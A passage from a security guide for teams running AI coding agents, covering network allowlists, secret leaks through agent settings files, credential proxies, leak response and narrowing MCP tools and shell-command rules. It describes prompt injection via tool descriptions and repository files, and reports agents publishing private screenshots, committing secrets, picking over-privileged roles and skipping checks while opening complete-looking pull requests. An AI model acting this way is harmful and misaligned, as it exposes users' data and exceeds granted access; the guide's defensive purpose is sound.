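The team first needs to find out what the build contacts. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* is a free tool that blocks every domain not on its list and logs each request. A developer can permit the npm registry, run the install and the tests, and look in the log for anything the firewall blocked. It might take a few runs to find every address, because a build often stops at its first failed download. The result might look like this:

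| Address in the log | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Public packages | Allow |
| `packages.example.com` | The private package | Allow only the `/web/` folder |
| A browser download site | Running the tests | Install the browser during setup |
| An analytics service | Usage reports from one package | Leave blocked |

In Copilot's settings, the team then turns off the recommended list for this repository and enters two addresses:

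```text
https://registry.npmjs.org/
https://packages.example.com/web/
```

These rules belong in the repository's settings. Organization-wide rules apply to all 40 repositories and can't be removed in an individual repository.

The team can install the browser in Copilot's setup steps because it chooses a version it trusts. The agent should install the new version of the dependency through the shell tool, where the firewall applies, because in the setup steps the dependency's install script would run outside the firewall.

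With Codex, the agent can't install anything while its internet access is off. The team can install the new version during setup, when the install script has full internet access, or permit the npm registry while the agent works. Permitting the registry is safer, especially if the team limits requests to reading. npm's security audit would fail under that limit because it sends data to the registry, so the team would have to run it elsewhere.

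When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The team should add an address to the allowlist only if the build needs it. For example, if the tests pass without access to an analytics service, that service can stay blocked.

The narrower list removes many routes for sending data out, but some remain. The npm registry accepts uploads as well as downloads, and Copilot can always reach the hosts it needs for GitHub, so the container should still hold no production secrets.

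### Keeping the environment working

A cloud environment needs maintenance because the project keeps changing. If setup finishes within about five minutes, Claude Code on the web saves a copy of the disk and starts later sessions from it. The copy expires after about seven days, and Anthropic also rebuilds it when someone changes the setup script or the permitted hosts. If the script doesn't specify exact versions, each rebuild may install different ones.

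An environment can also be missing a tool without anyone noticing. Anthropic suggests letting the setup script continue when a less important install fails, so that a brief network problem doesn't stop the session. But if a code checker fails to install, the saved copy of the environment won't include it, and sessions could run without it for a week. The agent may skip the check and still open a pull request that looks complete.

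The agent should run the tests before it edits any code. If they fail, the environment or the existing code has a problem, and the agent should stop and report it. The setup script can also check for each required tool and exit with an error if one is missing.

Some tasks are too long or too large for cloud containers. Copilot stops after 59 minutes, and teams can't extend this limit. Claude's machines have about 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk space, so a large build may fail there even if it works on a developer's workstation.

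### Missing context

A fresh copy of the repository lacks the developer's uncommitted edits, personal settings and locally installed tools. Copilot can change only one repository per task and, by default, can read only that repository. This limits the damage Copilot can do, but it also prevents Copilot from checking how another repository uses a function it is about to rename.

Giving a cloud agent more context usually widens its reach. For example, Cursor describes how to connect an agent to a private database through a tunnel. The agent can then run more realistic tests, but it can also read or damage whatever the login permits. A small database of invented records is usually a better choice.

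It isn't clear how much missing context affects the finished work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have reused. Such comments were more common in larger repositories, and human pull requests showed a similar pattern. But many agents' pull requests come from the accounts of developers who know the project and may have supplied the context themselves. The study's automatic method also missed many references, so the true share is probably higher.

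### Source code that remains in the cloud

Moving an agent from a laptop to the cloud puts a copy of the source code on the provider's systems, sometimes for much longer than the task takes. Cursor deletes the agent's machine after a period of inactivity, but encrypted snapshots of its disk can remain until they have gone unused for 90 days. Each new run from a snapshot restarts the 90 days, and customers can't delete snapshots on demand. Cursor also keeps the conversation, including the agent's tool calls, indefinitely by default, though customers can delete it.

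Anthropic pauses a session's machine after a few minutes without activity and saves its files so the developer can return to the session later. If Anthropic has reclaimed the machine by then, it creates a new one and restores the conversation.

Rules that block one kind of tool from reading files may not apply to another. Administrators can tell GitHub Copilot to ignore certain files, but its cloud agent can still read and change them. Files too sensitive for the provider to hold should stay in a repository that no cloud agent can access.

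### What happens to the pull requests

Researchers have measured, mostly in public repositories, how often people accept agents' pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed agent pull requests in repositories with at least 500 GitHub stars. People merged 6,774 of them, or 61%.

That count comes from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), a widely used part of AIDev covers December 2024 to July 2025, and about 65% of its pull requests come from Codex. The results therefore describe older models and mostly reflect Codex.

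*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people were more likely to merge Claude's pull requests than those from Copilot, Cursor or Devin. This doesn't necessarily mean Claude writes better code, because developers may give each agent different work in different repositories.

Acceptance also depends heavily on the project's habits. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software faster. The odds that a repository would accept a new fix were 30% higher for each additional ten percentage points in its earlier merge rate. In the repositories that accepted nearly everything, people merged 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of the merged fixes had no third-party review. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that fixes are being merged without independent review.

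*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) also found a gap in review. Among contributors without special privileges in the repository, agents' pull requests received an outside review 63.6% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people's. The difference remained after controlling for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the popularity of the repository. This is a serious problem for a tiered policy, which relies on someone reading an unattended agent's work before it is merged.

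AI-generated code may take more effort for people to review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. A round can be a single question or a long discussion, so this doesn't show how much more time reviewers spent.

Automated reviewers can help, but they don't seem to replace people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) found that 45.2% of agents' pull requests were merged when only review bots had commented, compared with 68.4% when only people had. The bots didn't necessarily cause the difference, since people may comment mainly on work they already want, but much of the bots' feedback was noise. Copilot checks its own work for security flaws, leaked passwords and vulnerable packages before finishing, which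 should save reviewers some time, but such checks are less likely to detect that the agent solved the wrong problem.

Some problems get past both kinds of review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study that used automated code checkers to identify problems introduced by agents, and 22.7% of those problems were still in the latest version of the repositories. Many such problems are minor, but a change can be merged without anyone having found them.

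Review time is likely to limit how many agents the ten-person team can usefully run. If each upgrade takes 20 minutes to review, the 39 pull requests that follow the trial upgrade will take 13 hours to review, however quickly the agents finish. The team could keep the queue short by running upgrades in batches of five and finishing the reviews of one batch before starting the next. GitHub reports the median time to merge, but the team should also count how many merged changes it later has to fix or undo. If merging gets faster while that number rises, reviewers are probably approving changes too quickly.

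## Keeping secrets out of the repository and away from the agent

By the time a reviewer notices a password in an agent's pull request, the agent has already pushed it to the shared server. The team then has to treat the password as exposed, even if nobody merges the change. Secrets are safer where an agent can't commit them, and safer still where it can't read them.

### Why deleting a secret doesn't remove it

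Git stores every committed version of a file. If a developer deletes a password in a later commit, anyone with the repository can still read it in the earlier one. Clones (copies of the repository on other computers) and forks (copies under other accounts on the hosting service) normally include this history.

Developers can rewrite a branch's history to remove the commit with the secret, but existing clones and forks keep the old commits, and the hosting service may too. Help Net Security's *Developer errors lead to long-term exposure of sensitive data in Git repos* (2024) reports Aqua Security's finding that commits stayed accessible on services such as GitHub and GitLab after developers had overwritten or deleted them. Most scanners check only what a clone contains, so they miss almost 18% of secrets, according to Aqua.

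Secrets left in old copies of a repository can be valuable to an attacker. The security company Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found that 65% had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. According to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, tokens that one company had left in a deleted fork gave access to a thousand private models.

Fewer people can see a private repository, but developers seem to take less care there. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain secrets written into the code (TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*). Every cloud agent that works on such a repository gets a copy of those secrets.

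### How agents add new routes

Developers committed passwords to repositories long before they used coding agents, but agents add new ways for secrets to get into a repository. An agent reads files that hold secrets, writes files that developers seldom open, and often makes the commit itself.

Goldberg reports in *From .env to Leakage* that Claude Code automatically loaded secrets from projects' `.env` files. Once a secret is in the prompt, it goes to the model provider, and the agent may repeat it in a command or a summary.

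The agent may also write the secret to disk. Apiiro, an application security company, found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files, deployment notes and the auto-approve settings of Copilot in the editor VS Code (Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*). A password can end up in a deployment note because it makes the note more useful to the next session. Secrets are also common in configuration files for MCP servers. TechRadar notes that the servers' own documentation often recommends putting credentials there, and GitGuardian counted more than 24,000 secrets exposed this way in 2025.

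Some agents publish private material without being asked. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal company images in public GitHub repositories. Developers had asked agents to prove that user interface fixes worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through the browser, so some agents working from the command line put the screenshots in new public repositories. The images included customer billing records. They weren't credentials, but an agent could just as easily publish a log file containing a password this way.

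### How "don't ask again" saved passwords

The best-documented leak of this kind comes from a feature meant to reduce approval fatigue. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves an allow rule for that command in `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project folder. If the rule records the exact command, any password in the command is saved too.

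For example, the first rule below stores a database password, and the second stores only the name of a variable that holds it:

```text
Bash(psql "postgresql://app:EXAMPLE-PASSWORD@db.example.com/web" -c "select 1")
Bash(psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "select 1")
```

Developers aren't supposed to commit this settings file, so when Claude Code creates it, it adds the file's name to the developer's global ignore list, which tells git on that computer to leave the file out of commits. As Apiiro points out, the list isn't copied with the project. It doesn't cover a clone on another machine, a folder that becomes a repository later, or a file that somebody has already committed. A developer writing for ironPeak describes approving commands after glancing at them for half a second, and only later noticing that the settings file, with secrets in it, was in the repository.

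Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories between 1 and 3 November 2026. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* gives the fullest breakdown of the results. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories, and 1,122 of the copies (1.1%) held at least one real secret. Those 1,122 copies contained 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organizations were affected.

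Apiiro also published a larger total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. According to iTnews, this total covers the settings files plus older versions of them, a shared settings file that teams commit on purpose, and saved chat transcripts. The additional sources added 1,160 secrets and, if the smaller count covers 1,105 repositories, 889 repositories. Cybernews, however, attributes the larger total to the settings files alone.

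In 539 of the 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets (49%), Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file containing the secret. The developer may have asked Claude to commit everything, and that commit may not have been the one that added the secret, so the figure doesn't show how often Claude chose to publish a secret. But it does show that agents often committed the file, so a rule that depends on a person noticing the file is weak.

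GitGuardian's count, published on 9 November, is about twelve times as large as Apiiro's wider count. According to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), GitGuardian included everything pushed to GitHub over 22 months, including material later deleted.

| Count | What it covers | Repositories | Distinct secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, settings files | Copies public on 1–3 November 2026 | 1,105 | 1,379 |
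| Apiiro, wider count | Also older versions, shared settings and chat transcripts | 1,994 | 2,539 |
| GitGuardian | Pushed between January 2025 and 7 November 2026 | 23,276 | 31,088 |

Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets it found worked, though one organization confirmed that its key had been live. Of the 31,088 secrets GitGuardian found, 5,343 (17%) worked when it detected them. Neither count measures the risk for a typical Claude Code user, because both come from files that somebody had already made public.

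Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that Claude Code sets Git to ignore the file when creating it, so people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in. GitGuardian disputes this. In all of the about 3,000 occurrences it reviewed, the secret was in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. GitGuardian has the better case, since the gaps in the ignore list explain how a file that Claude Code wrote could get into a commit.

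The monthly number of leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why. Developers may be saving fewer rules now that auto mode is the default, but the figures don't show whether they are. The decline doesn't mean the problem is fixed, because Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's current models. Cherny recommended auto mode over permission rules, then conceded that the same exposure could happen in auto mode. Anthropic planned to prototype fixes, including basic secret scanning, but said they might not solve the problem.

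### Whether agents leak more than people

GitGuardian's annual report found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. According to daily.dev's summary of the report, commits that Claude Code co-authored leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% across public GitHub.

The record total is partly a result of more code. TechRadar reports that public commits grew by 43% in the same year, so the number of new secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

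The gap between 3.2% and 1.5% is harder to interpret. Developers may use Claude Code more for new projects that connect to many services, where anyone would handle more keys. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026) attributes the gap to the pace of work and says it "isn't about one assistant being uniquely careless". The published figures don't compare similar tasks done with and without the agent, which would be necessary to separate its effect. GitGuardian and Apiiro also benefit commercially when leaks look alarming, but their counts are still good evidence that the leaks happen and of where to look for them.

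### Taking inventory and moving secrets to a store

A team should first list its secrets, because it can't protect ones it has forgotten. To find them, it should search its repositories and their history, developers' project folders, environment variables, pipeline settings and MCP configuration. Apiiro adds the folders that agents create, such as `.claude/`, `.cursor/` and `.gemini/`, and says developers should treat them like a `.env` file. The search should also cover the team's chat and ticket systems, because GitGuardian traces 28% of incidents to collaboration and productivity tools.

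For each secret, the list should record what it opens, what uses it and whether an agent needs it. Part of the list for the ten-person team might look like this:

| Secret | What uses it | Does an agent need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production database password | The web application | No | Remove it from every laptop |
| Private package registry token | Builds and agents | Yes, to install packages | Issue a token that can only download |
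| Test database password | The tests | Yes | Use a database of invented records |
| Package publishing token | The release pipeline | No | Replace it with a token issued for each release |

A scan won't find a password that looks like an ordinary word, so it helps to search for the names of risky files as well when taking inventory. The team should also ask developers which accounts they log in to from the terminal.

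Next, the team moves the remaining secrets to a secret store, or secrets manager, a service that keeps secrets encrypted and gives each one only to the people and programs allowed to use it. The code then contains a name, such as `DATABASE_URL`, and the application receives the value when it starts. If an agent commits the code or saves the command in a settings file, it saves only the name.

A secrets store doesn't protect a secret after delivering it. An agent that starts the application under the same account may be able to read the value from the running program or make the program print it. If the developer is logged in to the store's command-line tool, the agent may be able to request secrets directly. The agent should run without that login, and the team should give each value only to the process that needs it.

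Filtering secrets out of the agent's environment helps only if the filter covers every tool. Microsoft (2026) found that the version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub pipelines removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool could still reach them. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.128.

### Ignore files and what they leave readable

A `.gitignore` file in the repository lists the files that git should leave out of commits. Unlike a developer's global list, everyone who clones the project gets it. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends adding this line to every repository:

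```text
.claude/settings.local.json
```

The same file should list `.env` and any folder where an agent keeps transcripts or notes. GitLab's paid plans let teams add the line to a project template, so new projects start with it.

An ignore rule has no effect on a file that git already tracks. The team has to remove the file from tracking first, which leaves it on the disk but takes it out of future commits. A developer or an agent can also override the rule and add the file.

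Files can also leave the project without git, through published packages and container images. In April 2026, Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* reported that 428 of about 46,500 packages published to the npm registry included the Claude Code settings file, and 33 copies of the file contained credentials. GitGuardian found 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, where developers share ready-made containers, and a single Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of one image. Before publishing a package or an image, the team should list its contents and check for files that should stay private.

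An agent can still open a secrets file that is listed in `.gitignore` or that it has been told not to read. Read limits can prevent this if they cover both shell commands and the file-reading tool. Moving the file out of every folder the agent can read also prevents it, and the team may not need the file at all once the secrets are in a secrets store.

### Scanning before a commit and blocking at the server

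A secret scanner searches text for passwords and keys. Developers can run one as a pre-commit hook, which blocks the commit if the scanner finds something. A leak caught here does little harm because the secret hasn't left the laptop, though it may still be in the agent's conversation.

Scanners can miss many secrets. Of the 1,122 files in which Apiiro's method found a secret, the popular scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they caught 907, or 81%, and missed 215. Both flagged only 300 of the same files, so running two scanners finds far more than running either alone. The real miss rate may be higher, because the 1,122 files exclude any whose secrets Apiiro's method also missed.

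Scanners detect secrets mainly by their format. Many services issue keys that start with a fixed prefix or consist of a long random string, and a scanner can recognize either. A database password has no such format, so when it follows `PGPASSWORD=` in a command, the scanner treats it as an ordinary word. A team can write its own rules for the commands it uses, such as flagging any text after `PGPASSWORD=` that isn't a variable name. These rules will produce some false alarms, but a developer can dismiss most of them at a glance.

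Pre-commit hooks also run only on machines where someone has installed them, and a developer or agent can skip them. The server should therefore check every push as well. GitLab offers two kinds of check, which have different gaps:

- **A push rule by file name** rejects any push that adds the settings file, whatever it contains. It applies only to files being added, so changes to a copy that git already tracks still get through. A rule that an administrator sets for a group of projects applies automatically only to projects created afterwards, so the team has to add it to existing ones.
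- **Secret Push Protection** checks the contents of each push whatever the file is called. According to the Japanese edition of GitLab's guide, it rejects known token formats, which leaves out most plain passwords.

GitHub has a similar feature, also called push protection. The file-name rule and the content check work well together, since a file-name rule would have stopped the 215 files that both scanners missed. Neither finds secrets already on the server. To find those, GitLab can scan every project and its history on a schedule, and individual projects can't switch the scan off.

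Server rules in a company's GitHub settings don't apply to repositories under employees' own usernames, which is where the images were in 93% of the cases Glow Labs studied. At one manufacturer, the security team missed the leak because the agent had published from a laptop to a personal account. To prevent such leaks, the team has to limit which accounts and repositories the agent's credentials can access.

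### Short-lived and narrow credentials

Every step so far lets some secrets through, so the last step is to make a leaked secret less useful. This means using credentials that expire soon after they are issued and work for only a few actions on a few resources.

Release pipelines are a good place to start. Many teams store a permanent cloud key in the pipeline's settings. Most large cloud providers can instead issue a temporary token each time the pipeline runs:

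1. The pipeline asks the code-hosting service for a signed statement of which repository and branch it is running for.
2. It sends the statement to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the details with a rule the team has written.
4. If they match, it issues a token that expires after a short time, often an hour.

The rule needs to name the branch as well as the repository. Otherwise, a pipeline on any branch could get the token, including a branch that a cloud agent has just pushed.

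A token that expires in an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old commit a year later, but the short lifetime does little to stop malware that uses the token immediately. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages and ran TruffleHog on victims' machines to look for secrets. A download-only registry token helps against such malware because it can't be used to publish packages, even right after it is stolen.

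Some services offer only permanent keys with broad access. The team should keep these in the secrets store, replace them on a schedule and avoid giving them to an agent.

### Proxies that add the credential outside the sandbox

An agent can often use a service without holding the credential for it. The agent sends its request to a proxy outside the sandbox. If the proxy allows the request, it adds the credential and forwards the request to the service. Searching files or listing environment variables inside the sandbox then doesn't reveal the credential.

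Claude Code on the web does this for git. When Anthropic introduced it in October 2025, a push worked like this:

1. The agent runs `git push` in its sandbox. Git logs in to Anthropic's proxy with a credential made for that purpose and limited in scope, which isn't the developer's GitHub token.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and inspects the push, including the repository and branch it is meant for.
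3. If the push passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and sends it on.

If a malicious package takes over the sandbox, it can read the limited credential but not the GitHub token. It can still send requests through the proxy, so the damage depends on what the proxy allows. Because the proxy no longer limits pushes to one branch, the team's branch rules on GitHub matter more.

A proxy that adds credentials needs to make at least four checks:

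- The request comes from the session that the credential belongs to, and not from another sandbox or another program on the machine.
- The destination is exactly the service that issued the credential, both at the start and after any redirect. A proxy that sends the credential to the wrong server has leaked it.
- The action is one the task needs, such as downloading a package but not publishing one.
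- The response doesn't include the credential, for example in an error message that repeats the request.

These checks are easy to get wrong because the proxy and the destination server may interpret the same request differently. Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Sandboxes (CVE-2026-136998) on 30 November 2026, and users of the product need the update. A team can also test a credential proxy with a fake key by sending requests to a server the team controls and confirming that the key never arrives there.

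For the ten-person team, the private package registry is a good candidate for the proxy. The proxy could add the token only to download requests for `packages.example.com/web/`, so the cloud agents would install packages without receiving it. The production database is a poor candidate because the agent could still read customer records through the connection, even though the proxy would hide the password.

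Proxies take work to set up, and most handle only web requests, so databases and older internal services may need a different tool. A narrowly scoped, short-lived token inside the sandbox is a reasonable substitute if it can only download packages.

### Responding to a leak

If a developer finds `.claude/settings.local.json` in a public repository with the production database password in one of its rules, Apiiro recommends replacing every credential the file has ever held before cleaning up. Deleting the file first would leave a working password in every copy that someone else has made.

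The team **revokes the password** by disabling it at the database, which immediately makes every copy useless, including copies nobody knows about. If the application uses the same password, this takes the product offline until the team supplies a new one. If there is no sign of misuse, the team might first spend a few minutes preparing the replacement so it can switch over immediately. If someone else is already using the password, the outage is probably less harmful than waiting. Separate credentials for each program make this decision easier because revoking one breaks only the program that uses it.

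Many organizations never get this far. According to GitGuardian, 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 still worked in 2026.

To check how the password was used, the team reads the database logs from the date of the first commit that contained it, which may be months before anyone noticed. It looks for connections from unfamiliar addresses, large exports and new accounts. An intruder may have created another login, which would still work after the password is revoked, and sessions already open may stay open until someone ends them. The team should also save the logs before they expire. If customer records may have leaked, it needs legal advice about whom to notify.

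The developer puts the new password in the secret store and gives it only the permissions the application needs. Where possible, a full replacement should wait for the log check, because an intruder with another way in could steal the new password too. The developer also deletes the saved rule from the settings file and changes the command to use a variable, since otherwise the new password could end up in the same file the next time someone approves the command. An agent can help find where the old password was used, but a person should enter the new one outside the agent's session.

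To clean the history, the team removes the file from tracking, adds it to `.gitignore` and rewrites the commits that contained it. It then asks the hosting service to remove any cached copies and fork owners to delete theirs. Everyone on the team needs a fresh clone, because a push from an old one could bring the deleted commits back. The team should also withdraw any packages or images that include the file.

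This step comes last because it is slow and may never be complete. Apiiro identified 211 public duplicates of the repositories it studied, and Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* (2026) warns that a copy may survive even after a team has replaced its keys and rewritten its history. Once the password is revoked, nobody can use those copies to open the database. A small team with a private repository might reasonably decide that rewriting the history isn't worth the disruption.

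When a leak involves material that nobody can revoke, such as the billing screenshots Glow Labs found, the team should instead take the public copy down first and then find out who downloaded it.

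## Choosing the tools and commands an agent may use

An agent can misuse a credential it has never seen if one of its tools uses that credential. For example, an agent with a tool for closing GitHub issues can close the wrong one even if a proxy holds the token. The team therefore has to choose which tools each agent gets and which shell commands it can run without asking.

### How an MCP server presents its tools

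When a session starts, the harness fetches a list of tools from each connected MCP server. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. A tool for reading a bug report, for example, might accept a repository name and an issue number. The harness adds the list to the prompt, and the model can call these tools like any others. The harness passes each call to the server, which runs it with the server's own credentials.

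The model relies on tool descriptions written by the server's author to choose a tool. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* warns of "tool poisoning", where a malicious server hides instructions in a description and the model follows them as if they came from the developer. The descriptions are in the prompt before the agent calls any tool, so even a server the agent never uses can affect it.

A team choosing tools for its agents will find a great many, most of them written by people it doesn't know. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

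### Five levels of access

A team can narrow an agent's access at five levels:

| Level | What the team decides | Example with GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Which servers the agent connects to | GitHub, but not the company's email |
| Tool | Which of a server's tools the agent can call | Read an issue, but not close one |
| Arguments | Which values a call may contain | Only the repository `example/web` |
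| Data returned | Which parts of a result reach the prompt | The bug report without the customer's email address |
| Sub-agent | How much of this access a second agent receives | An agent that only runs tests gets no GitHub tools |

Choosing which servers and tools an agent may use doesn't control how it uses them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they limited which tools a model could call but didn't, by default, check whether each call was authorized.

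A list of permitted tools can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task also needs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) examined 629 recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a test in which an agent handles email, chat, travel and banking. Some of the malicious calls did the same kind of thing as a step in the user's own task. A rule restricting the tool's arguments might stop such a call, for example by allowing the agent to email only Alice.

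A limit on one tool also does little if another tool has wider access. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* describes an agent whose file tools can open only files in the project's repository that `.gitignore` doesn't exclude. But the same agent's shell commands can reach every file the developer can.

When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should get only the access its part of the task needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets a limit on access for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text or tool output. The agent can later request access for a sub-agent, but only within that limit, so text planted in the repository can't raise the limit.

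Reports from sub-agents also need care. Anthropic warns that an agent may trust them more than raw tool output, even though they can repeat an attacker's instructions.

### Selecting tools for a task

Teams shouldn't give an agent every tool and expect it to choose the least powerful one that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked the action.

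Labelling each tool with its level of access might make an agent less likely to choose one with more access than the task needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) studies whether it does. Removing over-privileged tools is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model's choice.

A team can select tools in six steps:

1. Start from the task. List its steps and find a tool for each one, instead of looking through a server's catalogue for anything useful. If the agent can do a step with a command in its sandbox, it doesn't need an MCP tool for it.
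2. Prefer read-only tools. Anthropic notes that a team can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to production. The team still has to check what the tool can read.
3. Check who maintains the server. The service's own company is usually a safer choice than an unknown developer, but the team should also look at how quickly the maintainer fixes security flaws. GitLab advises reviewing a server's permissions and the data it can access before enabling it.
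4. Pin the version, so the server doesn't update itself. Before moving to a new version, compare the tools and their descriptions with the old ones, since an update can add a tool that writes.
5. Test the server on fake data. Give it an account with invented records and check what it reads, changes and sends elsewhere.
6. Record an owner and an expiry date. The owner answers questions about the server, and the agent loses access on that date unless the owner renews it.

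An expiry date is useful because people rarely remove access that still works. Three or six months is reasonable for a server that developers use every week, while access to a server for a single migration should expire when the migration ends.

Parkinson and colleagues propose much shorter time limits. Their agent would start with little access and request more for a few minutes at a time. Each request would draw on a budget that refills, and writing would use more of it than reading, and administration more than writing. They haven't tested the idea. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that MCP's own guidance already recommends something similar, starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed.

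### Local and remote servers

A local MCP server runs on the developer's machine. The team can read its code and pin its version, so it changes only when someone installs an update. A remote server runs on its provider's machines, and the provider can change its behavior at any time after the team has approved it. Anthropic says it addresses this by continuing to review the connectors in its own directory, and it advises people to treat remote tools outside the directory as untrusted.

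Local servers can be riskier than remote ones because they usually run outside the agent's sandbox with the developer's access. A malicious one can then read files that a remote server can't reach. A team that won't read the code gains less from a local server and might prefer a remote one from a company it already trusts with the same data. If it chooses a local server from an unfamiliar author, it can run the server in a container.

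Reviewing a tool's code and pinning its version do not control the data it returns. A GitHub connector may pass every malware check and still load a README file containing an attacker's instructions, because it returns whatever is in the repository. Anthropic therefore recommends scanning the results of tools that use the network as thoroughly as web pages, before the model reads them. If injected instructions lead the agent to send data out, the log may show only a successful, authorized request.

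Larger organizations can publish their approved servers in an MCP registry, a catalogue that developers' tools read. This makes vetted servers easy to find and gives the team one place to record owners and versions. How well it keeps other servers out depends on the product. Checking a server's name, for example, doesn't establish which program will run, and an editor that doesn't read the registry won't enforce it.

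Before relying on a registry for GitHub Copilot, an administrator should check GitHub's current documentation for which editors enforce it and whether it covers local servers. They should then try to start an unlisted server on an ordinary developer's machine. A registry approves a server as a whole, so the team still has to limit the server's tools and credentials.

### Cutting a GitHub server down to what bug fixes need

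Suppose the ten-person team connects a local agent to GitHub's MCP server so that it can fix bugs in one private repository. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a developer who logs in with an older type of GitHub token that has the broad `repo` permission gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. The tools work in every repository the developer can access. Summarizing one repository's issues would require only two of them, both read-only.

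Fixing a bug takes slightly more. The team goes through the steps and decides what each one needs:

| Step | What the agent uses |
|---|---|
| Read the bug report and its comments | A GitHub tool that reads issues |
| Look for earlier reports of the same bug | A GitHub tool that lists issues |
| Find out why an automated check failed | A GitHub tool that reads check results |
| Read and edit the code, and run the tests | The local copy of the repository, in the sandbox |
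| Push the branch | Git, after the developer approves |
| Open a draft pull request | A GitHub tool that creates pull requests |

This leaves four GitHub tools, only one of which can write. The team removes the tools for closing issues, merging, deleting files and creating repositories. It also leaves out the server's tools for editing code, because the agent can edit the local copy, and those tools would let it change the shared repository without going through git.

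Next, the team replaces the token with a fine-grained one, which GitHub can limit to one repository and to certain kinds of action. This one can read issues and checks, and can write only to pull requests. The tool list and the token each block some actions that the other would allow. Permission to write to pull requests allows more than opening a draft, but the agent has no tool for the rest. If an update adds a tool that deletes files, the token will block it. The token also stops the agent from reading the team's other private repositories. Planted instructions have led agents to read such repositories before.

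If the developer is logged in to GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, an agent with shell access could use that login to do what the MCP server no longer allows. The sandbox should block the agent's access to that login.

For bugs that customers report on the public page, the team can also remove the two issue tools, because a developer writes the agent's task.

The team then tests the setup on a repository of invented bugs. It asks the agent to fix a bug, close an issue and read a second repository. Only the bug fix should succeed. Some later tasks will need more access. It is better to give them a separate setup than to add tools to this one, which would slowly bring the number of tools back towards 40.

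### How a command rule works

Shell commands need different rules, because one shell tool can run thousands of programs. Most products let a team write rules about the text of a command. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published two of the rules it uses for Codex. The first covers pull requests:

```text
prefix_rule(
  pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
  decision = "allow",
)
```

This is a prefix rule, which compares the start of a command with a pattern. The first word must be `gh`, the second `pr`, and the third either `view` or `list`, and anything can follow. The second rule does the same for `kubectl`, the command-line program for Kubernetes, which runs applications across a group of servers. The rule covers `get`, `describe` and `logs`, which show information about what is running.

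With these two rules, commands would be sorted as follows:

| Command | Matches? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `gh pr view 41` | Yes | The first three words fit the pattern |
| `gh pr merge 41` | No | `merge` isn't in the pattern |
| `kubectl logs web-1` | Yes | `logs` is one of the three permitted words |
| `kubectl delete pod web-1` | No | `delete` isn't in the pattern |
| `kubectl -n staging get pods` | No | An option comes before `get` |

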